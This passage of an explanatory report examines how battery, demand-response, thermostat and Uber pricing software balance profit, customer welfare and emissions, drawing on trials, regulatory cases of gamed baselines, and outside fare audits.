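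A fairer test of the deduction would compare commercial batteries whose owners applied just before April 2020 with those whose owners applied just after. The earlier group could keep the old operating requirements, while the later group had to meet the emissions target. The two groups should have had similar equipment and tariffs, unless developers rushed to apply under the old rules.

Cycling requirements help by discouraging owners from leaving batteries idle, which uses power without avoiding any emissions. But they probably don't explain the recent gains, because the average cut in emissions grew even as the share of home batteries completing fewer than 52 cycles a year rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024. More cycling can also raise emissions if the battery charges at night. Tesla warned the commission that a battery that had met its target in summer might have to keep cycling in winter,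 when the difference between clean and dirty hours is small, and lose some of its emissions savings.

The evidence for solar pairing is stronger. In 2024, home batteries that charged from the household's solar panels reduced emissions by more than 22 kg per kWh, while those without panels raised them by 7 kg. Both groups discharged during peak hours, but the batteries without panels charged overnight. The benefit comes mainly from timing. Storing solar power keeps it off the grid, so another power station may have to replace it, but at midday the replacement is relatively clean. In principle, a battery without panels could get much the same benefit by charging from the grid at midday.

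Tariffs determine how minimising bills affects emissions. In Itron's 2016 simulation, minimising bills raised emissions from commercial batteries by roughly 15 kg per kWh of capacity. In Verdant's 2024 simulation, it cut them by 31 kg per kWh. Emissions could therefore have fallen even if no operator gave them more weight. However, Verdant allowed batteries at sites with solar panels to charge only from those panels, so some of the reduction follows from that rule. The grid had also changed between the two years.

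Some tariffs for electric vehicle owners make night-time power cheap, which encourages them to charge home batteries from the grid overnight. This may be why about 6% of home batteries with solar panels charged overnight in 2024, twice the share in 2023. A federal tax credit once required batteries to take at least 75% of their charge from on-site renewables such as solar panels, but Congress has since dropped that condition. Batteries that charged overnight and discharged in the expensive hours saved their owners $33 per kWh of capacity, compared with $21 for those that charged from solar and discharged at the same times. But they raised emissions by 5 kg per kWh, while solar-charged batteries as a whole cut them by 22 kg. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, overnight charging saved owners an extra $12 per kWh and added 27 kg of emissions, a gain of about 44 cents per extra kilogram.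 The $1-per-kilogram deduction would have made solar charging the better choice financially, but home batteries are exempt from it.

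## Demand response and the consumption that did not happen

Demand response pays customers for electricity they did not use after being asked to cut back. A meter can record the energy going into and out of a battery, but it cannot record consumption that did not happen. Someone has to estimate what a home or factory would have used without the request, and this estimate, called the baseline, affects the payment as much as the meter reading does.

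### From a meter reading to a payment

*Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple baseline that a Canadian utility used in a trial to reward households.

1. The utility picks a three-hour event, such as 5 to 8 p.m., and notifies the household.
2. It looks up how much the household used between 5 and 8 p.m. on the last five weekdays, leaving out any days with events.
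3. It averages those figures to get the baseline.
4. It subtracts what the household used during the event and pays a reward based on the difference.

Suppose a home has a baseline of 3.0 kWh and uses 2.2 kWh during the event. The utility credits it with saving 0.8 kWh. If the household had raised its baseline to 3.5 kWh, the utility would credit it with saving 1.3 kWh for the same use.

To raise the average by 0.5 kWh, the household would have to use an extra 2.5 kWh over the five evenings, which might cost about 40 cents. The trial normally paid $1 for a cut of 10%, $2 for 30% and $3 for 50%, in Canadian dollars. The higher baseline would turn a cut of 27% into one of 37% and double the reward to $2. The utility guarded against this by not telling households how it calculated the baseline. It also gave at most 21 hours' notice, so nobody knew an event was coming while the baseline was still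 being set. But keeping the calculation secret also prevents honest households from checking their own payments.

Baselines can also be wrong when nobody manipulates them. A family that goes on holiday will seem to have made a large cut. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty explain in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* that baselines often understate savings on hot days. Utilities tend to call events on the hottest days of the year, when air conditioners would have run more than on any recent ordinary day. If the home above would have used 3.6 kWh in that heat, it saved 1.4 kWh, but the utility credits it with only 0.8.

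Liddell and colleagues correct for the weather by matching each participant with a similar household outside the programme:

saving = (participant's ordinary use − participant's event use) − (match's ordinary use − match's event use)

If the matched household went from 3.0 kWh on ordinary days to 3.6 kWh on the event day, the saving is (3.0 − 2.2) − (3.0 − 3.6), or 1.4 kWh. Participants can't raise this figure much by wasting electricity beforehand, because the evaluator would then match them with households that normally use more. But the method assumes the two households would have reacted to the heat in the same way.

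### Reductions that regulators found to be false

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States. Its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde, an industrial gas company, earned millions of dollars from the baseline at a plant in Indiana. The plant separates air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, and needs up to 330 megawatts (MW).

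The regional grid operator, MISO, calculated the plant's baseline from its average use on certain days in the previous 45. It normally left out days on which it had accepted an offer from Linde to cut consumption. This rule is sensible because those days would otherwise lower the baseline, but it allowed Linde to keep its baseline high for weeks. Linde ran the plant at a high level for about seven days without offering any cuts, which set the baseline for the next 38 days. It then ran the plant at a lower level, as it had already planned, and sold the difference as a reduction each day.

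From 2020, Linde also ran some equipment solely to raise its baseline and vented the resulting gases into the air, so the programme caused some of the electricity use it was meant to reduce.

The reductions were false because Linde had fixed its schedule in advance and did not change it when MISO accepted its offers. Meter readings alone could not have proved this, because a plant that really cut its use whenever MISO accepted an offer could have produced the same readings. A scheduling program could produce the same pattern without anyone intending to cheat, if it was set to minimise the plant's costs and its inputs included the payment rule.

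Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty. The local utility, NIPSCO, which had sold the reductions on Linde's behalf, agreed to return $7.7 million. Both companies accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. NIPSCO had passed its share of the cost on to its customers, and the settlement required it to arrange refunds for them.

In another case, FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2024) found that the company Ketchup Caddy and its owner, Philip Mango, had registered customers for demand response without their knowledge or consent. The company took customer data from a utility's website and used it to make offers in MISO's capacity market, which pays participants to commit to being available when the grid needs them. FERC fined the company $25 million and Mango $1.5 million, and Mango also had to return $506,502, according to Utility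 Dive.

The largest recent case involved energy efficiency, where savings are also measured against an estimate of what people would otherwise have consumed. In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million after finding that the company's project had not reduced energy use. American Efficient has denied wrongdoing, as E&E News reports in *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*.

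### What trials of thermostats found

Despite these cases, trials with proper comparison groups show that demand response can reduce consumption, especially when software makes the adjustment.

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied 2,133 thermostats in Ontario. Ecobee, which makes the thermostats, had invited 1,319 randomly chosen owners to turn on a feature that cools the house before electricity becomes expensive and then lets it warm up. In the expensive hours, from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m., the feature reduced air conditioner running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%. It saved households 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day.

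During those hours, the feature moved indoor temperatures 0.20 to 0.25 degrees further, on average, from what people preferred. The discomfort was mostly in households that were usually at home during the day. About two-thirds of the sample saved energy without becoming less comfortable. Customers seldom overrode the feature, but on days when they did, they cancelled out its savings.

Ecobee also lets customers choose how much comfort to give up, using a slider from 1 to 5. At 1 the price feature does nothing, and at 5 it makes its largest adjustments. The slider is a rare example of a weight that the customer can see and change, though Ecobee still influences the outcome by setting the default to 4.

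In the Canadian utility's trial, making cuts automatic by default made a larger difference than raising the rewards. Bailey and colleagues gave about 1,000 households their own random schedules of events, so that each household's ordinary days could serve as a comparison. When the utility automatically turned down heaters, water heaters and car chargers, households used 26.3% less during events. Households with the same equipment that had to press a button cut their use by only 4.8%, barely different from the 5.3% in homes without the equipment. Roughly doubling the rewards for large cuts had no statistically significant effect.

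Handing over control deterred few households. An earlier version of the paper, *Centralized vs Decentralized Demand Response* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024), reports that 42% of households offered the automatic programme accepted it, compared with 48% for the version with a button. Since few households intervene, the objective in the operator's software largely determines when they use less.

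Override rates vary between programmes. In a pilot described in NRECA's *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021), participants opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter ones. The average home reduced its demand by 0.94 kilowatts (kW) in summer and 1.9 kW in winter. (NRECA represents American electric cooperatives.)

Liddell and colleagues evaluated a thermostat programme run by SMUD, Sacramento's community-owned utility, over four summers. From 2023 to 2025, homes under ordinary automatic control used 0.74 kW less on average during events, a cut of about 24%. Homes that also paid an extra 50 cents per kWh during events cut their use by 0.98 kW, but SMUD had mostly recruited customers who were likely to save money on that tariff anyway. It would take a randomised trial to tell how much of the difference came from the price.

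SMUD also tried staggering its events, with some homes starting later than others. The table gives the average reduction per home in four-hour events in 2024.

| | Highest hour | Lowest hour | Average over the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All homes start together | 1.32 kW | 0.34 kW | 0.70 kW |
| Staggered starts | 0.66 kW | 0.48 kW | 0.54 kW |

Staggering saved 23% less electricity but raised the reduction in the weakest hour by 41%. That hour determines how much the programme counts towards the capacity SMUD must have available, so the utility has a financial reason to prefer the schedule that saves less. Liddell and colleagues point out that the need for a steady reduction comes from accounting rules and planning software, not from the grid itself.

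These evaluations report electricity use, comfort and money, which are not enough to calculate the effect on emissions. As with batteries, that effect depends on marginal emissions at the times when consumption falls and rises. SMUD's participants used more electricity before events, when thermostats cooled homes in advance, and again afterwards. SMUD aims to eliminate its carbon emissions by 2030 and expects demand response to help, but the evaluation gives no figure for emissions.

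### Nest Renew, from cleaner power to grid capacity

Google presented Nest Renew in 2021 mainly as a way to use cleaner power. Google's *Support clean energy right from home with Nest Renew* led with shifting energy use to cleaner hours and offered shifts to cheaper hours only to customers whose prices varied by time of day. St. John's *Google Nest thermostats will soon help you use more* reports that Ben Brown, then at Google and later the head of Renew Home, described one of the two objectives as making better use of clean energy already on the grid.

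Clean hours and cheap hours can differ. On a sunny spring day, power at 4 p.m. may be clean but expensive, while power at 10 p.m. is cheap but comes from gas. Google initially avoided the conflict by not running the two modes together, although it planned to combine them later. A later Google help page described a separate switch for each mode but did not explain what would happen if a household turned on both and they conflicted.

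In 2024, Nest Renew merged with OhmConnect, a demand response company, to form Renew Home, according to With Great Power's *How millions of small shifts make gigawatts of energy capacity*. Renew Home also took over Rush Hour Rewards, so one company now runs both the service for households and the events that utilities pay for. In *Building the largest sustainable power plant on the grid*, Renew Home told existing customers they could keep using Nest Renew "uninterrupted".

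The service continued, but its description changed. The 2026 help page puts cleaner power and grid stress under one switch, so a household can no longer accept shifts for cleaner power while refusing those that an energy company requests. Households can still control price-based shifts separately. Renew Home turns price-based shifts on automatically for customers who have linked their energy account and pay prices that vary by time of day.

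The shifts may also have become larger. When Google opened Nest Renew to the general public, its *Support a clean energy future with Nest Renew* said that temperature changes were generally below one degree Fahrenheit. The Google help page said that shifts for cleaner power usually lasted no more than an hour. Renew Home's *Demand Flexibility as Affordability Solution* (2026) describes shifts of 0.5 to 2 degrees lasting one to two hours. That presentation is about selling capacity to the grid, so everyday shifts for cleaner power may still be smaller.

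The stated priorities now also include relief for a strained grid, which energy companies may pay for. They still include clean power, which the current help page, Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features*, mentions before price. None of this shows whether the software now gives emissions less weight. An investigator could test that by fitting a rule to shifts from before 2024, using the emissions forecasts available at the time, and applying it unchanged to later ones. Checking a log of the reason for each shift would be simpler, if Renew Home keeps one and will share it.

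### What the published savings leave out

Households receive too little information to do this themselves. Google's *Learn about Nest Renew* explains that the service estimates savings by comparing how long a heating or cooling system ran with how long it would have run at "comfortable temperatures". Google works these out from the customer's past year of thermostat activity. The estimate therefore includes savings from turning the heating down at night or when nobody is home, so customers can't tell from it how much Energy Shift contributed.

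Renew Home says that Californian customers whose prices varied by time of day saved about $35 in the summer of 2025, compared with customers in the same postal code whose prices did not vary. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since people who are often out in the afternoon have more reason to choose a tariff with expensive afternoons.

The company has studied the effect on the grid in more detail. Renew Home's *Scaling Residential Demand Response by Prioritizing Comfort* (2025) analysed 25 million shifts in 4.1 million households. The shifts reduced demand by 0.82 kW per thermostat in the first hour, compared with 1.04 kW for traditional demand response. Renew Home also reported a reduction of 223 MW for two hours in a separate Californian test in September 2025. That figure assumes that each thermostat controls an air conditioner drawing 2.5 kW. If the true average were 2 kW,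 the reduction would be about 178 MW.

Measured emissions are harder to find. St. John reported that at launch, the research organisation RMI projected that a million thermostats using the free features could avoid about a million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. This seems high, because if power in the cleaner hour causes 0.2 kg less carbon dioxide per kWh, each thermostat would have to shift 5,000 kWh a year to avoid one ton, or 2,000 hours of use by a 2.5 kW air conditioner. Google later estimated that early users had prioritised cleaner energy for over 20 million hours, but that figure doesn't measure how much cleaner the power was.

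### Who gains from a dispatch

Renew Home is an aggregator, a company that combines small reductions in electricity use from many customers and sells them to utilities or grid operators. In *the grid needs flexibility households can live with*, an article it sponsored, Renew Home says its capacity is available without recruiting any new households. It also argues that some of the value should go back to the homes that create it.

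If thermostats already shift consumption out of the evening because of the customer's tariff, a utility that pays for those shifts won't reduce demand any further. Payment could still keep households enrolled, or let the utility choose when the shifts happen. The randomised trials that Renew Home proposes could measure the effect of a shift by leaving some thermostats alone, but they would not show how many shifts would have happened without the utility's money.

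Even a genuine reduction can benefit the utility and the aggregator at the household's expense. Suppose a local power line is overloaded from 2 to 4 p.m. on a sunny day, so the aggregator lets homes in the area warm up. One home uses 2.2 kWh instead of 3.0, then an extra 0.6 kWh after 4 p.m. to cool down again. In this invented example:

- The household pays 20 cents per kWh before 4 p.m. and 45 cents afterwards.
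- The utility pays 5 cents per kWh for wholesale power before 4 p.m. and 15 cents afterwards.
- Relief on the line is worth 60 cents per kWh to the utility, which pays the aggregator 30 cents per kWh of credited reduction.
- Marginal emissions are 0.20 kg per kWh before 4 p.m. and 0.45 kg afterwards.

| | Benefit | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 48 cents of relief on the line and 11 cents more from the household | 5 cents more for wholesale power and 24 cents to the aggregator | 30 cents better off, before other costs |
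| Aggregator | 24 cents from the utility | None counted | 24 cents better off |
| Household | 16 cents saved before 4 p.m. | 27 cents more after 4 p.m. | 11 cents worse off, in a warmer house |
| Emissions | 0.16 kg avoided | 0.27 kg added | 0.11 kg higher |

If the baseline were 3.5 kWh instead of 3.0, the aggregator would receive 39 cents for the same event and the utility's gain would fall from 30 cents to 15. Nothing would change for the household or the climate. The aggregator could make up the household's loss by passing on 11 cents of its payment.

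Software that maximised the aggregator's revenue would make this dispatch, while software that minimised the household's bill or emissions would not. An investigator can therefore learn more about the software's objective from events like this than from a hot evening when power is scarce, expensive and dirty, because software with any of the three objectives would cut consumption then.

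## Estimating Uber's objective from Uber's own data

Uber has given a few economists access to records far more detailed than anything a household can get from a thermostat company. The records showed where drivers were, what fare each rider saw, and which riders closed the app without requesting a car. They were used to study who gains from surge pricing, and one of the economists also tried to infer what Uber was trying to achieve with its fares.

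### How low fares can reduce the number of trips

When a ride-hailing app has few idle drivers, the nearest one is likely to be far away, and a driver on the way to a distant pickup can't carry anyone else. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, show how this can get out of hand. If a trip takes t minutes and the drive to the pickup takes T minutes, each ride occupies a driver for t + T minutes, so

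trips per minute = (drivers − idle drivers) / (t + T)

Having fewer idle drivers increases the top of the fraction but also lengthens T, because pickups take longer. Suppose 100 drivers are working and trips take 15 minutes. With 36 idle drivers, the average pickup takes 3 minutes, and that time doubles whenever the number of idle drivers falls to a quarter of what it was.

| Idle drivers | Driving to a pickup | Carrying a rider | Average pickup time | Trips per hour |
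|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 11 | 53 | 3 minutes | 213 |
| 9 | 26 | 65 | 6 minutes | 260 |
| 4 | 36 | 60 | 9 minutes | 240 |
| 1 | 54 | 45 | 18 minutes | 180 |

At first, extra requests put idle drivers to work. Beyond a certain point, more requests reduce the number of trips the same 100 drivers can complete. Drivers then earn less, some go home, and the shortage gets worse. A higher fare stops this cycle by reducing requests.

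Castillo and colleagues found the same pattern in Uber's Manhattan trips from December 2016 to February 2017. For a given number of drivers, the number of trips rose and then fell as pickup times grew longer. When there were too few idle drivers relative to those heading to pickups, cancellations and the share of customers who got no ride both rose steeply.

A platform that charges the same fare at all hours has to set it high enough for the busiest hours. In the 2017 simulation, the single fare that gave the best outcome for everyone combined was at the 92nd percentile of the fares the platform would charge over the week if it could vary them. Surge pricing can therefore make most rides cheaper.

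Uber could also prevent long pickups by matching riders only with nearby drivers and making everyone else queue. In the published version of the paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), Castillo, Knoepfle (who worked at Uber) and Weyl conclude that some changes to matching would work but that surge pricing performs better. The case against queues is partly commercial, because Uber's product leaders, according to the 2017 draft, would be reluctant to stop showing riders a car on its way as soon as they request one.

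### Half a million trips in Houston

The matching failure explains why fares should rise at busy times, but not how high they should be overall or who gains. Castillo (2025) studied those questions in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, using data from Houston. The paper's October 2020 draft, which describes the design in detail, covers about half a million trips in the city centre between 16 March and 8 April 2017. Uber had no rival app there at the time because Lyft had left Houston over a rule on drivers' background checks and did not return until May.

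Fares rise when demand is high, so a simple comparison could make it look as if high fares attract riders. Castillo avoided this problem by using the way Uber rounded its surge multipliers, the numbers by which it multiplied fares. The algorithm calculated a precise multiplier for each area about 400 metres across and rounded it to the nearest tenth. It then smoothed the results across time and neighbouring areas and rounded again.

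Ignoring the smoothing, suppose the algorithm calculates 1.44 in one area and 1.46 in another. Riders see fares based on 1.4 in the first and 1.5 in the second. For a trip that normally costs $12.30, including a $2.30 booking fee that Uber did not multiply, the fares are $16.30 and $17.30. Conditions in the two areas are almost the same, so if riders in the second request fewer trips, the likely cause is the extra dollar. Castillo combined many small differences, at low and high multipliers, to estimate how riders respond to larger changes. The method assumes that nothing else makes demand jump at the points where the rounding changes. Comparisons based on the same rounding also showed that drivers tend to move towards areas with higher multipliers.

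To measure how much riders dislike waiting, Castillo compared people in the same area during the same two minutes. One might see a pickup time of one minute while another, half a block away, sees three because the driver has to go around the block. On average, riders valued a one-minute shorter wait at $2.63. A 10% higher fare reduced requests by only about 1.8%.

These are immediate responses from people who have already opened the app. To estimate slower responses, Castillo used experiments from other cities. Uber had given riders in five Latin American cities discounts of 10% or 20% for a week, and the results implied that a 10% lower fare would increase trips by about 6%. An experiment with Uber drivers in Boston provided the estimate of how many more drivers work when they expect to earn more.

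The model combines these estimates. Riders decide whether to open the app based on the fares and waits they expect, then decide whether to request a trip based on the fares and waits the app shows them. Drivers decide whether to start work based on expected hourly earnings, and when idle they tend to move towards areas where they can earn more. The model offers each request to the nearest available driver, then to the next nearest if the first does not accept. Castillo ran the simulation repeatedly until riders' and drivers' expectations matched what happened in it. In the final run, 79.2% of riders saw no surge, compared with 77.8% in the real data.

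### Who gains from surge pricing

Castillo compares surge pricing with a single multiplier that Uber chooses and applies everywhere at all times. Riders' benefit is the value they get from trips beyond what they pay, after allowing for the wait. Drivers' benefit is what they earn beyond their driving costs and the value of their time elsewhere. The total benefit also includes Uber's profit and a small amount of tax.

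The estimates changed considerably between versions of the paper. Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019) quotes the earliest of these four, and Castillo's January 2020 draft of *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* gives the second. All figures are percentages of gross revenue.

| Version | Total | Riders | Drivers | Uber's current profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | +3.66 | +6.52 | −1.63 | −1.18 |
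| January 2020 draft | +3.53 | +6.97 | −1.97 | −1.42 |
| October 2020 draft | +1.59 | +5.25 | −1.81 | −1.77 |
| Published in 2025 | +2.15 | +3.57 | −0.98 | −0.50 |

In every version, riders gain while drivers and Uber lose. By the published figures, on a $12 fare, roughly the average in the 2020 drafts, riders gain about 43 cents, drivers lose 12 cents and Uber loses 6 cents. These amounts are small compared with the value of the whole service. The review *ride hailing and urban transportation* cites an estimate that riders get $1.60 of benefit for every dollar they spend on UberX, Uber's standard service.

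Drivers lose mainly because surge pricing lets Uber charge less on average, and shorter waits between trips don't make up for the lower fares. According to the published abstract, drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. Research on two Chinese cities had a similar result, with full-time drivers gaining least from surge pricing, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers*. However, *Market Formation, Pricing, and Revenue Sharing in Ride Hailing Services*, which uses data from China's largest ride platform, finds that surge pricing benefits both the platform and drivers as a group. Castillo notes that an earlier version of that study had no data on riders' waiting times.

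The results also cast some doubt on Uber's claim that surge pricing is about reliability. At the same average fare, surge pricing shortens waits, especially the longest ones. In the January 2020 draft, the longest 1% of pickup times fall by more than a minute. But without surge pricing, Uber would probably charge a higher fare at all times, which would also keep waits short. According to a footnote in the October 2020 draft, surge pricing makes the average pickup longer than it would be at that higher fare, and riders are better off only because they pay less.

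### What the fares imply about Uber's aims

Castillo also simulated scaling all of Uber's surge multipliers up or down by the same factor. In the October 2020 draft, Uber's profit and drivers' benefit kept rising with fares across the whole range. Riders' benefit was highest at exactly the level Uber charged, because at lower fares longer waits would have outweighed the savings. The sum of the three was highest at fares well above the actual ones. Uber therefore seemed to be setting its overall fare level to maximize riders' benefit alone.

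The published paper's abstract does not repeat this finding about the fare level, so it is safest to treat the finding as a result of the draft. The abstract does report that surge pricing reduces Uber's current profit. Uber chose to use surge pricing anyway, which also suggests that it was not simply maximising current profit.

The January 2020 draft had used the same Houston data to infer a different objective. In that version, Castillo assumed that Uber had chosen its commission rate and its overall fare level to maximise

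profit + a × riders' benefit + b × drivers' benefit

If both choices were the best available, a small change in either could not improve the total. That gives two equations, enough to solve for the two weights. The weights were 0.804 for riders and 0.262 for drivers, so Uber would have given up as much as 80 cents of profit for a dollar of benefit to riders. In that draft, riders would have been better off with lower fares than Uber charged.

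The two drafts used the same Uber fares from those weeks but different assumptions. In January, Castillo assumed that a 10% rise in expected earnings would bring out about 4% more drivers. The October draft used 12%, based on the Boston experiment. If drivers respond more strongly to pay, higher fares shorten waits more, which raises the fare level that is best for riders. The October draft also let riders' responses vary with their income. These changes probably explain most of the difference.

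Even with the October assumptions, many sets of weights fit the fares. An appendix to that draft gives separate weights to Uber's profit, drivers and four groups of riders. Occasional and low-income riders would prefer lower fares, while Uber, its drivers and better-off riders would prefer higher ones. A larger weight on profit can therefore lead to the same fares if occasional and low-income riders also get a larger weight.

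### Was Uber really giving up profit?

The finding that Uber could have earned more by charging more depends heavily on how many trips it would have lost. By Castillo's figures, Uber kept about $2.50 of a $12 fare after paying the driver, taxes, card fees and insurance. Raising the fare by 10% would have increased that margin by about 12%. If Houston's riders had responded to higher fares as riders did in the Latin American experiments, Uber would have lost about 6% of its trips, but its profit would have risen by about 5%.

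However, Castillo mentions that Uber's internal models assumed a stronger response, with a long-run elasticity of −1.2. At that elasticity, Uber would have lost about 11% of its trips, and its profit would have barely changed. This calculation leaves out the shorter waits that higher fares bring, which would have won back some riders. Even so, managers who trusted the internal figure may have believed their fares were already close to the most profitable level.

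The evidence from surge pricing itself has a similar problem. Castillo reran the October model with demand elasticities of −1 and −1.5, leaving the other assumptions unchanged. Riders still gained from surge pricing, but so did drivers and Uber. If demand was that elastic, Uber's use of surge pricing is not evidence that it was willing to sacrifice profit.

### Concern for riders or investment in future profit

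If Uber's fares were below the most profitable level, the company may have valued riders' welfare for its own sake, or it may have seen low fares as an investment that would keep customers coming back. Castillo favours the second explanation, noting that Uber had lost money since it was founded and aimed to maximise its value to shareholders. Both explanations fit the fares of spring 2017 equally well, but later data could help distinguish between them.

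One source is the Latin American discount experiment, if Uber kept the riders' later records. Because Uber chose at random who got a discount, the lower fares would explain any lasting difference between the groups. If riders who had paid less for a week were still taking more trips months later, Uber could compare the extra profit with the cost of the discount. If they were not, low fares look like a poor investment. But a week may be too short to form a habit, and Uber may have expected a better return than it got.

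Researchers could also compare regular riders with one-time visitors to a city. Visitors bring little repeat business, so charging them equally low fares would suggest that Uber gives weight to riders' welfare. The riders compared would have to be equally sensitive to price, because a company that gives any weight to profit will tend to charge more to people who are less likely to refuse a high fare.

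The most obvious test is whether Uber later raised its fares towards the most profitable level, since an investment has to pay off eventually. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025) notes that Uber has since become profitable, but lower costs or lower driver pay could explain that. A researcher would need to estimate the most profitable fare again with new data and allow for Lyft's return, which probably lowered that fare. Even if Uber's fares now matched it, Uber might have been collecting on its investment as planned, or it might once have cared about riders and then stopped. The discount experiment is more useful because it can show whether low fares made sense as an investment.

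### Repeating the study today

Castillo depended on Uber for the data and thanks several of its staff for their help. The simulation used Uber's actual surge algorithm, which Castillo could not publish. The algorithm set multipliers mainly from the numbers of available drivers and people opening the app. This did not reveal Uber's aims, so Castillo still had to infer them from the fares. Uber also would not disclose its insurance costs, which affect the profit estimates.

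Uber's involvement does not seem to have produced a flattering result, since every version finds that surge pricing hurts drivers. But other researchers cannot fully check the numbers, because *Econometrica*, which published the study, exempted Castillo from releasing some of the data. The journal provides the code with artificial data, which lets the code run but is not designed to reproduce the results.

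A new study would also need a different method. Uber stopped rounding its multipliers soon after the Houston period, which removed the small accidental price differences that made the original estimates possible. In 2017 drivers received a fixed percentage of the fare after the booking fee, so the fare determined their pay. Uber now sets fares and pay separately, so a researcher would have to estimate how it balances riders, drivers and profit in each. Uber could make this possible by randomly varying a small share of fares and pay offers and giving researchers the records.

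## Testing fares from the outside

Researchers who cannot get Uber's records can still use the app to request quotes for the same ride from many accounts at the same moment, then compare the prices. If the quotes match, nothing that differed between the customers affected the price on that occasion. If they don't, the customer may be the reason, but so may a few seconds' delay, a slightly different pickup point or a software fault. Researchers spend most of their effort ruling out those other causes.

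### Forty-three imitation phones

For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson wrote a script that imitated the Uber app on 43 accounts. Every five seconds, the script sent Uber a chosen location for each account, and Uber's servers replied with the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait and the surge multiplier. In the spring of 2015, the researchers spread these locations across midtown Manhattan for two weeks, then across downtown San Francisco for two more.

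The researchers had tested the method beforehand by putting all 43 phones in one spot for an hour, then repeating this in other spots over several days. Every phone showed exactly the same cars, wait times and surge multipliers. In places where no surge was likely, such as residential streets at 4 a.m., the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour, so the phones did not seem to push prices up. However, the researchers had created the accounts themselves and never requested a ride. Uber therefore had no travel history to use, and the test could not show whether it treated regular customers differently from one another.

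The readings showed that Uber divided each city into areas and updated each area's surge multiplier every five minutes. Two people a few metres apart could see different prices if a boundary ran between them. The multiplier tended to rise when waits grew longer and when pickups used nearly all the available cars. Chen and colleagues inferred that Uber wanted to keep some cars spare. That fits the stated aim of reliability, but a company interested only in profit would also charge more when cars were scarce.

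In the 2015 audit, slightly more drivers came online in an area when its multiplier was higher than its neighbours', but in five of the six areas, cars also became more likely to leave. The audit could not separate the effect of a surge from the effect of its cause, such as heavy traffic. Castillo, however, used Uber's own records from 2017 and found that drivers tend to move towards higher multipliers.

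In April 2015, some phones began to receive a different multiplier from others in the same area for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. About 90% of these episodes affected only one phone. The different multiplier always matched the one from the previous five minutes, which was usually lower. Chen and colleagues told Uber, whose engineers traced the problem to a bug that sent out-of-date multipliers to random customers. Someone comparing a few screenshots could easily have mistaken the bug for personalised pricing.

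In a simulation built from New York taxi records, Chen and colleagues' method captured 97% of the taxis and 95% of the pickups. But they could not see requests that found no driver, and when a car vanished from the app, they could not tell whether it had picked up a rider or the driver had stopped work. They also did not use the drivers' app, because Uber made drivers agree not to collect data from it. Their best models explained only 37% to 57% of the variation in the next multiplier, so Uber was probably using information they lacked, unless the multipliers were erratic. Uber's terms of service kept them from publishing their data, so other researchers cannot freely recheck the results.

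### 174 volunteers and 30 routes

In 2015, testers could see how far Uber had raised its standard fare from a single multiplier. Uber and Lyft now calculate a separate price for each trip and often take a discount off it, so testers have to collect full price quotes.

Consumer Reports tested rideshare fares in March and April 2026 with 174 volunteers. Its *Rideshare Deals* invited members to live online sessions and told them the apps might base prices on their spending habits. Between 33 and 65 people took part in each of three remote tests, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), an interview with the lead journalist, Derek Kravitz. Participants looked up the same rides, took screenshots and reported how often they used the apps. Some had location settings switched on, and some belonged to Uber's membership scheme.

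The remote tests covered 15 Uber routes and 15 Lyft routes in 17 states. On every route, the prices formed at least two groups that were 5% or more apart. Consumer Reports found a median gap of 42.4% between a route's highest and lowest groups. On a Lyft route in Kansas City, 55 volunteers saw 29 different prices. About half saw roughly $40, seven saw less than $31 and the highest price was around $65.

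Much of the spread came from discounts. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, their prices ran from about $55 to $60, a gap of 9%. Thirteen then got promotions of various sizes, and the final prices ran from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38%. Both companies say they use personal data to choose promotions but deny using it to set the base price. Consumer Reports does not dispute that denial, but it questions whether market conditions alone can explain the differences.

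Consumer Reports first put the median gap at 49.8%, then lowered it to 42.4% after Uber pointed out mistakes by three volunteers. Almost all of the drop came from removing five prices, out of hundreds, from one volunteer who had looked up rides booked in advance, which usually cost more. The correction supports Uber's earlier objection that a gap between the highest and lowest prices is very sensitive to outliers. The gap also tends to widen as more people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual price.

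### Did the volunteers ask at the same moment?

Uber's main objection is that its fares can change within seconds, while screenshots record only the minute. Uber also holds a quoted fare for a while so that it doesn't change while the rider decides, which means that a screenshot from 5:47 might show a price from 5:46. Consumer Reports says that volunteers generally priced a route within six minutes of one another. For Lyft, Patil (2026), in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing*, writes that prices can change meaningfully in two minutes. (Sid Patil runs Lyft's marketplace.)

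On a Lyft route in Atlanta, 37 volunteers recorded a fare at 8:26 p.m., and most saw a base price of either $12.92 to $12.94 or exactly $14.99. Either a single price change during that minute or a rule that sorted customers into two groups would explain the split. An investigator would need to know the order in which the volunteers requested fares to tell which it was.

Timing is a weaker explanation for the price differences on an Uber route in Florida. More than 40 volunteers saw a final price between $65.93 and $65.99, so the market can hardly have changed while most of them were looking. One volunteer, David, saw a base price of $98.95, about 50% higher, which a discount reduced to $89.05. A mistake is possible, because Uber found that another volunteer on this route had selected a different place with the same name. But the corrected article still included David's price.

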